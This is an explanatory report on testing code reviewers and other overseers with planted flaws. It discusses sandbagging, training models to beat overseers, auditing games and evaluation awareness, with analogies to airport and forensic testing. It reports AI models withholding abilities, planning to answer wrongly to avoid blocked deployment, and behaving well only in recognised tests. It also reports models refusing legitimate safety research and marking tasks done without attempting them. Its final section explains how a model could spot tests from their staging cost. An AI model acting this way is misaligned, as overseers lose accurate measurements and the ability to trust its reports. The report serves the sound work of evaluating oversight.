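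The company can still report the highest difficulty level at which its reviewer caught most of the flaws, as long as it also reports how many probes were at that level. If only three of the 60 flaws were that hard, a reviewer with an even chance of catching each one would catch all three one time in eight.

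## Checking that the test designers could and did try

When test designers (the people or AI models who write the flaws) target one particular reviewer, the number of attempts they need is a good measure of how hard the reviewer is to beat, but only if they were trying. Suppose 30 of the auditors' 60 changes contain flaws meant to get past the reviewer, and it flags all 30. The reviewer may be excellent, or the test designers may have lacked skill or not tried hard enough.

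Designers can fall short because they lack the skill, or because they have the skill but no time or incentive to use it. An AI designer might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability, perhaps to save the reviewer's weaknesses for later. All of these produce the same score as an excellent reviewer:

| Who wrote the 30 flaws | Flaws they could have got past the reviewer | Flaws they did get past it | Reviewer's score |
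|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who don't know where the reviewer is weak | 0 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| A skilled contractor with one afternoon and a fixed fee | 9 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| An AI model that knows the weaknesses and withholds them | 9 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| A skilled, determined author facing a much better reviewer | 0 | 0 | 30 of 30 |

The company hopes it is in the last row, but the score can't tell it so.

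How well the designers do their work can greatly change a test's result. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study in which the same AI monitor missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in a standard test, but up to 23% when the researchers prepared the attacks better.

If the test designers are human, auditors can at least compare them with the opponent in the adversary model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the two on labour and skills. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably both larger and more skilled than the whole group of lone terrorists it stands in for.

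Incentives are harder to see from outside. A designer who works for the team that built the reviewer may not be eager to expose its failures, much as the operators of a nuclear plant who run their own mock attack would like the plant's defenses to hold. Companies that sell tests to forensic laboratories face commercial pressure to keep them easy.

### Training a model to beat the overseer

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researchers at Redwood Research, proposed a way to rely less on the designer's goodwill. Testers train a model to produce work that looks good to the overseer but that the testers know is bad. If they succeed, they have found a weakness in the overseer. If they fail after a serious attempt, they have some evidence that the overseer is adequate for that model and that kind of work.

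To recognise bad work, the testers therefore need a method that the overseer lacks. They could pay for a much more careful check than the company can afford on every change. They could also choose a harm that is easy to verify, such as deleting a particular file that the author should not be able to reach. For forecasts, they could use an old question whose answer they now know, and show the overseer only what people knew at the time.

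In the simplest version, the model's reward during training is

R = αR₁ − (1 − α)R₂

R₁ is the overseer's rating of the work, R₂ is the rating from the trusted check, and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. When α is 1, the model is trained only to get high ratings from the overseer, as in ordinary training. As α falls, training increasingly rewards worse work, even when the overseer rates it lower.

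Suppose α is 0.5 and both ratings run from 0 to 1. A sound change that gets 0.9 from both earns a reward of 0, and so does an obviously broken change that gets 0.1 from both. A broken change that gets 0.85 from the reviewer and 0.1 from the trusted check earns 0.375, so training pushes the model towards changes like that one.

The testers repeat the training with several values of α. Among the models whose work the overseer rates about the same as normal work, they find the one whose work scores worst on the trusted check. Suppose the reviewer usually gives honest changes between 0.8 and 0.9. If a trained model's changes average 0.82 from the reviewer but score only 0.2 on the trusted check, the reviewer cannot be relied on to stop such an author.

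*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* applies the idea to a small artificial task based on the word game Codenames, using simulated overseers with known flaws. Better oversight techniques fully made up for these flaws but needed more computing power. Real overseers have flaws that nobody has listed, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method can be run than it is evidence that any real overseer would pass.

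### When a failed attempt is evidence

If the training fails to produce bad work that the overseer likes, the testers can conclude that oversight is adequate only under several assumptions.

The trusted check must be accurate, because training cannot reward damage that the check misses. The harm the testers chose must also be at least as easy to get past the overseer as the harm they fear. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's example, a model that deletes a marked file on a forbidden server first has to gain access to that server, which is also the hard part of a real attack. If deleting the file were much more conspicuous than the real attack, a failure to delete it unnoticed would be little evidence about the real attack.

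The result also applies only to the model and the kind of work in the test. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would rather repeat the test for every setting where a company uses a model than extrapolate from one setting to another. If the overseer relies on AI models, those models might cooperate with the author, so the testers have to evaluate the whole system. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect this evaluation to be possible in practice, but they found counterexamples to every formal procedure they tried.

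Finally, the training must bring out everything the model can do. People dispute this assumption most, because a model could avoid exploiting a weakness in the oversight during the test to save it for later.

The usual reply is that training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, regardless of the model's goals. But it can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. Shlegeris and Greenblatt give the example of a secret phrase that signals to other copies of a model when to rebel. If the model never produces the phrase during training, there is nothing to reward. They think testers can bring out a model's abilities in most important settings, except where rewards are extremely rare.

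That exception is a problem for oversight tests because a model will rarely be rewarded for getting a flaw past a reviewer that flags nearly everything. The results will therefore look the same whether the model never discovers the reviewer's weakness or avoids it. Testers can reduce the problem by rewarding partial success, for example by basing the reward on the reviewer's level of suspicion instead of a yes-or-no flag.

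Redwood Research also points out that sandbagging is risky for the model. If it holds back on only a few tasks, its results there may look suspiciously poor, and if it holds back on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. But recognizing suspiciously poor results requires knowing how well the model should do. Hardly anyone knows how many flaws a given model should be able to get past a given reviewer, so a model that sandbags when designing test cases would have little trouble looking normal.

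### The auditing game

It is very hard to tell a model that is holding back from one that is simply weak. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest between two teams to see whether current methods could do it. The project involved AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic.

The red team prepared five models. It had trained two to do badly on some tests unless the input contained a certain trigger, and the team could use the trigger to prove that the hidden ability was there. The other three were benign, but two had harmless oddities meant to cause confusion, and the third was a weak model padded to look larger.

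The blue team did not know which models were sandbagging and had to estimate the probability for each. To win, it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. Its members read records of the models' answers, by hand and with AI tools, and tried different prompts to see whether scores jumped. They also used simple classifiers to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. The table gives their estimates and whether each was correct.

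| Model | What it really was | First phase | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking puzzles | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Benign, a padded weak model | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

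So the blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average, but with only five models they would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

At the end of the first phase, the blue team recommended deploying only Cedar. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model so closely that its mistakes looked natural. The internal classifiers reacted to Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the classifiers enough to rely on them.

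**Training on one correct example restored the hidden performance.** For each test, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a record of a stronger model solving one problem. This revealed Cedar's hidden ability, and later analysis showed that it would also have worked on Oak. The blue team ran out of time before trying it on the hacking puzzles.

The method probably worked because the model still had the ability but had learned to answer badly under certain conditions. Training changes the model's internal numbers to make the correct answer more likely. As *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* explains, this change does not go through the model's reasoning, so the model has less opportunity to resist it than to resist a prompt. The talk's hope of removing sandbagging depends on the training tasks being of the same kind as the test tasks, and the game's results supported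 this. Training Cedar on one kind of task usually improved it on others, but Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking puzzles, hardly improved on those puzzles unless it was trained on them.

The same training caused false alarms because benign models can also improve. Baobab gained ten percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and the example showed how to beat it. Even for Oak, a real sandbagger, the size of the improvement was misleading. Training raised its score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, while supplying the trigger raised it by only 13.

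A practice round before the main game shows how much the designers' effort matters. The red team made only a "token effort", since the aim was to check the procedures. The blue team had 40 hours and fewer methods, yet it caught one of two sandbagging models, was moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign ones. In the main game, it had four times as many hours but did far worse against a red team that was trying. The practice round alone would have suggested that reading the models' answers worked fairly well.

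Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models they had trained to sabotage the company and two benign models. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither benign one. Because they had not trained the sabotaging models in concealment, Treutlein and colleagues concluded only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that sabotaged Anthropic openly.

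### What carries over to an AI that writes probes

If the auditors have an AI model write their flawed changes, they can't tell from weak flaws whether the model is unable or unwilling to write stronger ones. A model that can imitate a weaker model's wrong answers could presumably also write the flaws that a weaker model would write. Asking the model whether it tried its best is unlikely to help, since the game's sandbagging models did not incriminate themselves more often than the benign ones.

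Its written reasoning may be more useful. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, but a model that sandbagged on its own might have to reason about when to do it, and that reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. The auditors shouldn't count on this for long, though, because UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

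Training can remove sandbagging even if nobody can detect it. If the AI designer writes much better flaws after training, the auditors can use those flaws without knowing why the earlier ones were poor. They should still try to find out, because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, as UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes. That would be alarming if the same model also wrote the company's code.

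Some of the game's conditions do not apply to writing probes. The game's tests had known correct answers, and a stronger model supplied the examples. Nobody has a list of the best possible flaws for a particular reviewer, so the auditors can only train the designer on flaws that have already worked. UK AISI warns that such training may not be feasible for open-ended tasks where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate, and that outside testers often lack the access they need to train a model. The auditors' one advantage is that they can verify success by confirming that a flaw causes harm and that the reviewer missed it.

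A designer that chose to sandbag might also respond differently from the game's models. Taylor and Bloom suggest that it could be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about its strategy, or harder to correct, because it might adapt and resist. The two games used only ten models and one blue team in total, which is too few to estimate a reliable success rate for any of the methods.

### Designers that refuse

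An AI designer may also openly refuse the job. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The team asked them to help monitor or change an AI model's behaviour and looked for signs of sabotage. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and OpenAI's GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Newer models may behave differently.

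The refusals depended mostly on the purpose of the research. The two models sometimes objected to reducing another model's tendency to protect itself or to report wrongdoing. At other times they said that an AI should not help train itself, or that people should approve such a broad change first. The overall refusal rate was the same whether the research was on the assistant itself or on another model.

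The two models also refused some real work. When a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to format the descriptions of these test scenarios, it declined to assist with research involving deception or measuring harmful capabilities. A model asked to write flaws that a safety reviewer will miss could easily refuse for the same reason.

In some simulations, the model worked alone and had a tool for reporting that it had finished. Both models often used this tool without attempting the task, which a careless tester could record as a completed job. Some models also do poor work where others refuse. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a small experiment with older models, added that phrase to a request for harmless paraphrases. Two models then refused more often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash produced partial or degraded work instead of refusing.

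A refusal provides no information about the overseer, because the overseer never saw a flaw. Suppose the auditors ask an AI designer for 60 flawed changes. It refuses 15 times and hands in nine changes with no working flaw. The reviewer catches 33 of the other 36. If the auditors record only that three flaws got through in 60 requests, the reviewer seems to catch 95% of flaws, but the real figure is 92%.

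The refusals may also be concentrated in one class of flaw. If all 15 refused requests were to weaken password checks, the 92% would not measure how well the reviewer protects passwords. The auditors should report refusals and unusable changes by class, then get the missing flaws from someone else. They can also explain to the model why they need the flaws, although this does not always work. When Souly and colleagues gave the models a written justification for a different piece of research, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help but the Opus 4.5 preview still refused.

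### An overseer with a known flaw

The auditors can begin checking their designers by having them attack an overseer with a known weakness. They copy the reviewer and instruct the copy to ignore one kind of problem. Then they challenge the designers to get flaws past it, but don't tell them what changed.

*Increasing confidence in adversarial robustness evaluations* (2022) uses this approach for image classifiers, programs that recognise what is in a picture. If an attack fails to fool a classifier, either the classifier is robust or the attack is weak. The paper's test alters the problem so that a successful attack certainly exists, then checks whether the attacker finds it.

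If the damaged reviewer flagged everything the designers wrote, a perfect score by the real reviewer against the same designers would show very little. The auditors can make several damaged copies, with weaknesses from glaring to subtle, to see roughly how small a weakness the designers can find.

Designers who find every planted weakness might still miss a real one that is subtler or of a different kind. This check also cannot rule out sandbagging, because an AI designer that guesses what the check is for could exploit the planted weaknesses without revealing the real ones.

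### Misses found against effort

During the real test, the auditors should record every attempt and plot the number of different misses found so far against the hours spent. For an AI designer, they can use the number of attempts or the cost of computing instead. Here are two teams that found the same number of misses:

| Hours spent | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses found by team A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
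| Misses found by team B | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Team A has the worse result. It was still finding misses quickly when it stopped, so the company would probably learn more by paying for another 40 hours. Another bad result is a line that stays at zero because the designers made only a few attempts.

The auditors should also read the failed attempts. METR (2024) advises people who test AI models to make a basic effort first, then treat the remaining failures differently according to whether more work would easily fix them. METR based this advice on experience and had not tested it experimentally. More work could fix an attempt that failed because the designer misunderstood the company's code. If the flaw worked and the reviewer explained it correctly, the failure is better evidence that the reviewer is good.

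A curve that flattens out, like team B's, does not prove that few weaknesses remain. The designers may have become tired or run out of ideas, and a sandbagging model can produce the same curve by stopping at any point.

### A second team

The auditors can also hire a second team to attack the same reviewer, without showing that team the first team's flaws. If the first team found no misses and the second finds six in the same number of hours, the first team's clean result is no evidence that the reviewer is reliable. If each team finds six misses and none are the same, a third team would probably find more. The section on blind spots shows how to use the overlap to estimate how many remain. The next section covers a real example from airport screening, where local and headquarters testers got different results.

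Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence if they think alike. Two engineers who learned security from the same manual may overlook the same things, and two copies of one AI model are hardly separate teams. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes a similar point about AI systems that do safety research.

Their results share assumptions and methods, and the systems may share an underlying model, so the 2026 paper warns against adding up their findings as if each were independent. The auditors should choose a second team with a different background, or an AI model from a different developer. Even then, the check can't rule out a weakness that both checkers overlooked.

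### Training the AI designer on successful examples

If an AI model writes the probes, the auditors can train it on flaws that have already got past the reviewer, then see whether its probes improve. They should judge it on parts of the code that did not appear in the training examples, since otherwise it might just copy those examples.

If the model does much better after training, the auditors should discard the earlier result and use the later one. Suppose the model got one flaw in 30 past the reviewer before training and nine in 30 afterwards. The first result badly understated what the model could do, whether it was sandbagging, had misunderstood the task or has since learned something new. As the auditing game showed, the auditors can't tell from the improvement alone which of these happened.

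If training makes no difference, the model may still be withholding a class of flaw that was missing from the examples, as Oak did with its hacking ability. Redwood Research notes that training on human examples could also make a model worse, because models may do best with strategies that people wouldn't use. The auditors can partly avoid this by rewarding the model for results instead of showing it how to get them.

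### Paying for verified misses

A designer on a fixed fee earns the same for 30 weak flaws as for 30 good ones. The auditors can instead pay a bonus for each flaw that the reviewer let through and an engineer has confirmed to be harmful. For an AI designer, the equivalent is a reward during training.

To learn whether incentives were the problem, evaluators could pay one group of designers a fixed fee and a similar group by results, and give both the same number of hours. If the first group finds one case that the oversight misses and the second finds ten, the fixed-fee test mostly measured the designers' lack of motivation.

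Payment can also distort the work. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues suspect that the blue team exaggerated its probabilities because the rules required it to give a sandbagging model at least 90%. Designers who earn a bonus for every miss may submit the same successful flaw 20 times with small changes, so the auditors should pay in full only for the first of each kind. They might also pay more for serious flaws so that the designers don't concentrate on trivial ones.

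A bonus can't give designers a skill they lack, so a result of zero misses is ambiguous even if the bonus was generous. A bonus may also fail to motivate an AI model that values keeping a weakness secret more than the reward, particularly if the model never tries using the weakness during training.

### The variety of machine-written probes

An AI model can write hundreds of flaws in an afternoon, but many of them may be near copies. The auditors can sort the flaws by type and by the part of the code they affect, then calculate an effective number of types:

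N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Each p is one type's share of the probes, and k is the number of types. If 60 probes are spread evenly over 12 types, N is 12. If 45 belong to one type and 5 to each of three others, N is only about 1.7, so the set has less variety than one with two equally common types.

A low number is a bad result, especially if the reviewer is known to be good at the most common type. Human designers can have the same problem. Both sandbagging models in the main auditing game came from the same base model, and Taylor and Bloom think better communication between the two halves of the red team could have prevented this.

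The auditors can ask for more flaws of the rare types, or use several models as designers. But a high number shows only that the flaws differ in the ways the auditors chose to measure. All 12 types might be easy to catch, and a sandbagging model could write five flaws of each while leaving out a thirteenth type that the reviewer always misses.

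## Keeping the overseer from recognising the probes

Even skilled and motivated designers can produce a poor test if the overseer can tell which changes are probes. An overseer usually catches a flaw more easily when it knows it is looking at a probe, so the test will overstate how well the overseer does in ordinary work.

One reason to disguise the probes is that people and AI models may look harder when they think somebody is checking. Another is that recognising a probe can give away the answer. If every planted change contains a flaw and all 60 come from an account created last week, a reviewer could flag everything from that account without reading the code. The auditors already guard against this by counting a flaw as caught only if the reviewer identifies it. That rule can't correct for extra effort, because a reviewer that looks harder does identify the flaw.

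Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of flaws in changes it recognises as tests, but only 60% of equally difficult flaws elsewhere. If it recognises half of the 60 probes, it will catch about 47 of them, or 78%. The company would conclude that the reviewer misses about one flaw in five, when in ordinary work it misses two in five.

### Covert tests at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, sends undercover testers through its own checkpoints with guns and imitation bombs. In 2015 a contractor repeated the tests that airport staff had been running, and the screeners did worse. TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably been too high, partly because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret. It then set up a regular check in which local teams would keep testing their own airports and teams from headquarters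 would visit to run some of the same scenarios.

*Aviation Security* (2019), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, compared the local teams' test results with those of the headquarters teams. The review covered about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal 2018. At checkpoints, the local teams recorded higher detection rates in all three six-month periods, both for items hidden on the tester's body and for items in carry-on bags. The gap was always larger than TSA's limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the two sets of results agreed to within that limit. The detection rates are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the local tests overstated performance.

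GAO staff also watched 22 of these tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, and testing officials described this as routine. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew they were being tested because the testers always used the same bag. The screeners passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many of the headquarters tests.

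The teams also used different materials. About 80 local teams built their own threat items, using a standard kit for some parts and buying the rest. TSA officials told GAO that how a team builds an item and packs the bag can affect how easy the item is to detect. Some of the gap between local and headquarters results may therefore come from easier probes rather than from screeners recognising them, and GAO's comparison cannot separate the two. Local and headquarters results agreed on checked baggage, which is consistent with recognition being important, since the screeners there have less opportunity to notice a familiar official nearby.

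Another TSA office, Inspection, runs tests with much stricter secrecy. Specialists at headquarters build all the threat items and hide them the same way each time. Testers have a cover story for their journey and may not return to an airport within a set period. The airport's security director hears about the test only just before it starts. The team then tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because it cannot reliably stop the news from spreading once one checkpoint knows. Inspection also discards results from screeners who have encountered the same test item before. It writes its rules for excluding results before testing begins, so nobody can choose what to exclude after seeing the results.

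The inflated results mattered because TSA was reporting the local teams' detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of how well screeners performed. In October 2018, TSA told the office it was reassessing the figures. *Aviation Security* (Johnson, 2019), a June update to a House committee on GAO's findings, reports that the Department of Homeland Security had agreed to assess the secrecy and consistency of local tests and expected to finish by the end of July.

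The auditors of the code reviewer could easily repeat the local teams' mistakes. If they build all 60 changes from one template, the reviewer could learn to recognise it, just as screeners could learn to recognise a bag used for every test bomb. Submitting a change from the audit team's own account would also reveal the test, much as the coordinator's presence would at the checkpoint.

### Declared tests in forensic laboratories

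Forensic examiners, who compare fingerprints or bullets for the police, take regular proficiency tests to show they are competent. Most of these tests are declared, meaning the examiners know they are being tested. Laboratories need them for accreditation and usually buy them from a commercial supplier.

This gives the customer a reason to prefer an easy test. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Optimizing Human Performance in Crime Laboratories through Testing and Feedback* (2016) reports that the president of Collaborative Testing Services, a major test supplier, told the commission in 2015 that he had been under commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

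The test materials do seem easy. Kelley, Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing?*, surveyed 322 fingerprint examiners who had just taken one of the company's tests. The examiners made few errors and found the test relatively easy, and software rated the prints high in quality. They also said the items most like real casework were the hardest, and these items had the poorest prints. This is fairly good evidence that the test prints were clearer than ordinary ones, although it relies on examiners' impressions of their casework. Another survey gave less clear evidence. *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* reports that its 198 examiners also had high-quality prints and found the test easy, but considered it representative of casework.

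An examiner who knows about a test can also be misled by it. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that error rates on the company's firearms tests are generally 1% or less. In a 2023 test, however, examiners had to decide whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun, and none of the bullets did. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. But 19% of the answers about the other three were false matches.

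A committee of the firearms examiners' professional association asked some examiners who had made the mistake how it had happened. Some had wrongly assumed that there must be a match because they knew it was a test. An overseer that expects every test to contain a flaw could likewise raise false alarms on sound cases, but the auditors would never see this if every probe contained a flaw.

Copies of the 2023 test also differed in difficulty, a problem familiar to TSA. One committee member bought two copies and found that the bullets in one had marks clear enough for a definite answer, while those in the other did not. The 19% therefore can't be read purely as a measure of the examiners' skill.

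### Houston's blind programme

The Houston Forensic Science Center hides test cases among its ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team makes up each case, with an invented suspect and a real police case number. The evidence goes through the police property room like any other, and the request for analysis appears to come from a real officer who has agreed to lend their name. The team tells the officer about each case so that, if an analyst calls with a question, the officer doesn't give the test away by not recognising it.

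Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the team submitted 973 blind cases. The laboratory completed 901 of them in that time, all satisfactorily. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were taking part in a blind check of a colleague's work. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861 as tests, or about 6%. The rate was about 11% for seized drugs and about 3% for blood-alcohol and other toxicology cases.

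The details that gave the test cases away were often trivial. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. Several blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their results were almost identical. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold one. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test case because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

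The quality team learned about these giveaways by offering a Starbucks gift card to analysts who spotted a blind case, and those analysts had to explain what had made them suspicious. A wrong guess cost them a dollar. The team then corrected the problem, for example by writing forms with the wrong hand. However, the reward also made analysts unusually alert to possible tests, and an analyst who is looking for tests may also examine the evidence more closely.

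Recognition can't explain the perfect record, since analysts completed more than 800 cases satisfactorily without reporting any suspicion. The definition of "satisfactory" probably explains some of the record. In fingerprint cases, for instance, the laboratory counted a case as satisfactory even if the software's database search failed to list the person who had left the print. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, looked at 376 prints from 144 of Houston's blind cases. When the right person was in the database, only 41.7% of searches listed them. Examiners made no false identifications, but other kinds of error occurred.

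So the blind programme supports the claim that Houston's examiners rarely accuse the wrong person, which is very important in a crime laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that they identify the right one. The prints were not unusually clear. Their average quality was 53.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, and they were spread evenly across good, bad and very poor.

Giving laboratories both declared and blind samples would show how much the secrecy matters. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison that did this, and the laboratories made more errors on the blind samples, both false positives and false negatives. Methods have changed a great deal since then, so the result is better evidence about how people behave in tests than about how accurate laboratories are today.

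### Finding limits and estimating everyday errors

The National Commission on Forensic Science separates two uses of testing. Finding out where a method stops working requires cases hard enough to make it fail, while estimating how often examiners make mistakes in ordinary work requires cases like those in that work. A set of cases suited to one purpose will usually give misleading results for the other.

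For example, the auditors might want to know how far a flaw's cause can be from the changed lines before the reviewer misses it. They could write equal numbers of flaws with causes in the same function, elsewhere in the same file, in another file and in a separate program. If the reviewer caught 95%, 80%, 30% and 5% of them, the auditors would know roughly where it starts to miss most flaws. As with any mixed set, the 52.5% average would depend on which flaws the auditors chose, so it would not show the everyday detection rate.

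The commission worries that courts could use errors on very hard tests to discredit examiners in easy cases, which would make laboratories reluctant to take hard tests. A company could have the same problem if managers treated every miss on a hard probe as a fault in the reviewer. The auditors should label, before the test starts, which of the 60 changes are meant to find limits, so that nobody later quotes them as a sample of normal work.

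Secrecy matters less for the hard set. If an honest reviewer misses a flaw even when it knows it is being tested, the auditors have good reason to think it would miss that flaw on an ordinary day. Catching the flaw shows only that the reviewer can do so when warned. Measuring the everyday detection rate requires a blind test, because that rate depends on how carefully the reviewer normally looks.

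### When flaws are rare

A test can also make an overseer more careful by containing many flaws. People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening experiment, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%.

Something similar happens to experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed a much smaller share of the cancers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists.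 The radiologists in the later session probably also knew they were in a study, so rarity may not account for the whole difference. An oversight test that presents its probes in one batch likewise makes problems more common than in normal work, and probably lets the overseer know it is being tested.

Suppose the auditors give a human reviewer 60 flawed changes mixed with 60 sound ones, and the reviewer catches 57 of the flawed ones, a miss rate of 5%. If flaws are rarer in normal work and that rarity raises the miss rate fourfold, as it did in the baggage experiment, the reviewer would catch only 48 of the same 60. The increase won't be exactly fourfold in code review, but the auditors should expect the reviewer to miss a larger share of flaws in normal work than in the test.

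Spreading probes through ordinary work makes them harder to recognise, but it also makes flaws more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for a letter T among Ls. There was a T in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. People found more of these Ts when the team scattered 50 extra trials among the ordinary ones, each with a T and with feedback after the answer. The extra trials raised the overall share with a T from 10% to 25%. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

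The improvement was mostly limited to targets that resembled the probes. When people had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If the same thing happens in code review, planting many flaws in password checks would make an engineer better at spotting bad password checks for as long as the test lasts. The company could keep this benefit by running the probes permanently. But if it stops the test after a month, the measured rate will probably be higher than the engineer's actual rate in the months that follow.

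These experiments all tested people, so their results may not apply to AI reviewers. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which may have no close equivalent in an AI model. A model that reviews each change in a separate session also has no memory of how rare flaws were in earlier changes. Its training or instructions could still lead it to expect that most changes are sound, and a model that reads many changes in one session can infer this from the changes themselves.

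The auditors can measure directly how the rarity of flaws affects detection. They put the same flawed changes through the reviewer twice, once in long sessions where half of the changes are flawed and once in sessions where one in 100 is, using a fresh copy of the reviewer each time. If the detection rates are similar, the auditors don't need to worry much about rarity for that reviewer.

### AI models that notice tests

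AI models can sometimes tell that they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) quote a transcript in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, and planned to give some wrong answers on purpose. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics, so it submitted the correct answers instead. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but Kovařík and colleagues also cite other cases of models in public use recognising evaluations.

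A system can behave differently in tests without reasoning about them. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to stop digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking their speed in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others. An AI reviewer could pick up a similar habit if its training rewarded it for catching flaws in one recognisable kind of test case.

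Kovařík and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show why recognition matters so much when an AI system is strategic. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it only if it never writes insecure code in them. Users then give it 10,000 tasks. The assistant's goal is to write insecure code after its release, but doing so even once in testing would prevent the release.

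If the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, its best strategy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. The tests will then catch it 63% of the time. The other 37% of the time, it will pass them all and then write insecure code only about ten times, which severely limits the damage. The same calculation applies to a reviewer that wants to let flaws through. With 60 probes, its best strategy is to let through one flaw in 61, which again gives it a 37% chance of a perfect score.

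If the assistant can always tell when it is being tested, it can behave perfectly in every test and differently after release. Passing the tests is then no evidence of how it will behave once released, however many tests the company runs.

In the intermediate case, most tasks could be either real or a test, but some real tasks contain unmistakable evidence that they are real. The assistant can behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it sees that evidence. It will pass every test, so adding more tests makes no difference. But if unmistakable evidence appears mostly in tests, showing that they are tests, an ambiguous task is likely to be real and may be the assistant's best opportunity to misbehave. It will then take some risks on ambiguous tasks, and a test without giveaways can catch it.

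*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, a 2026 essay, argues that signs which appear only in real work can be more dangerous than signs which appear only in tests. A model that misbehaves whenever it sees no sign of a test will eventually misbehave in a test it fails to recognise. A strategic model would therefore be careful even when it saw no such sign. According to the essay, Claude, GPT and Gemini models all raised this point unprompted in May 2026, when asked how they would act if they were misaligned. Their answers show that the models can make the argument, but not that they would act on it.

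Recognising tests can inflate an overseer's measured detection rate even if the overseer doesn't reason strategically. The airport screeners had no hidden plan, but their scores were probably still too high because they could tell when they were being tested. The essay also suggests that recognising tests might be harmless in a model that doesn't reason strategically, which may be right about the risk of deliberate misbehaviour but is wrong about measuring detection rates.

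### What a test would have cost to stage

A strategic model could estimate how much its situation would have cost to stage. If the cost is far more than any tester would pay, the situation is probably real, so the model may not need to find any particular sign that it is.

A single file with an obvious security hole takes a few minutes to write, so a cautious model would treat it as a possible test. A project with years of history, thousands of customer reports and links to other working systems would be very hard to fake. The details also have to agree with one another. Ten invented details form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and 100 form 4,950. The tester has to get every pair right, because a few contradictions may be enough for the model to recognise the test.

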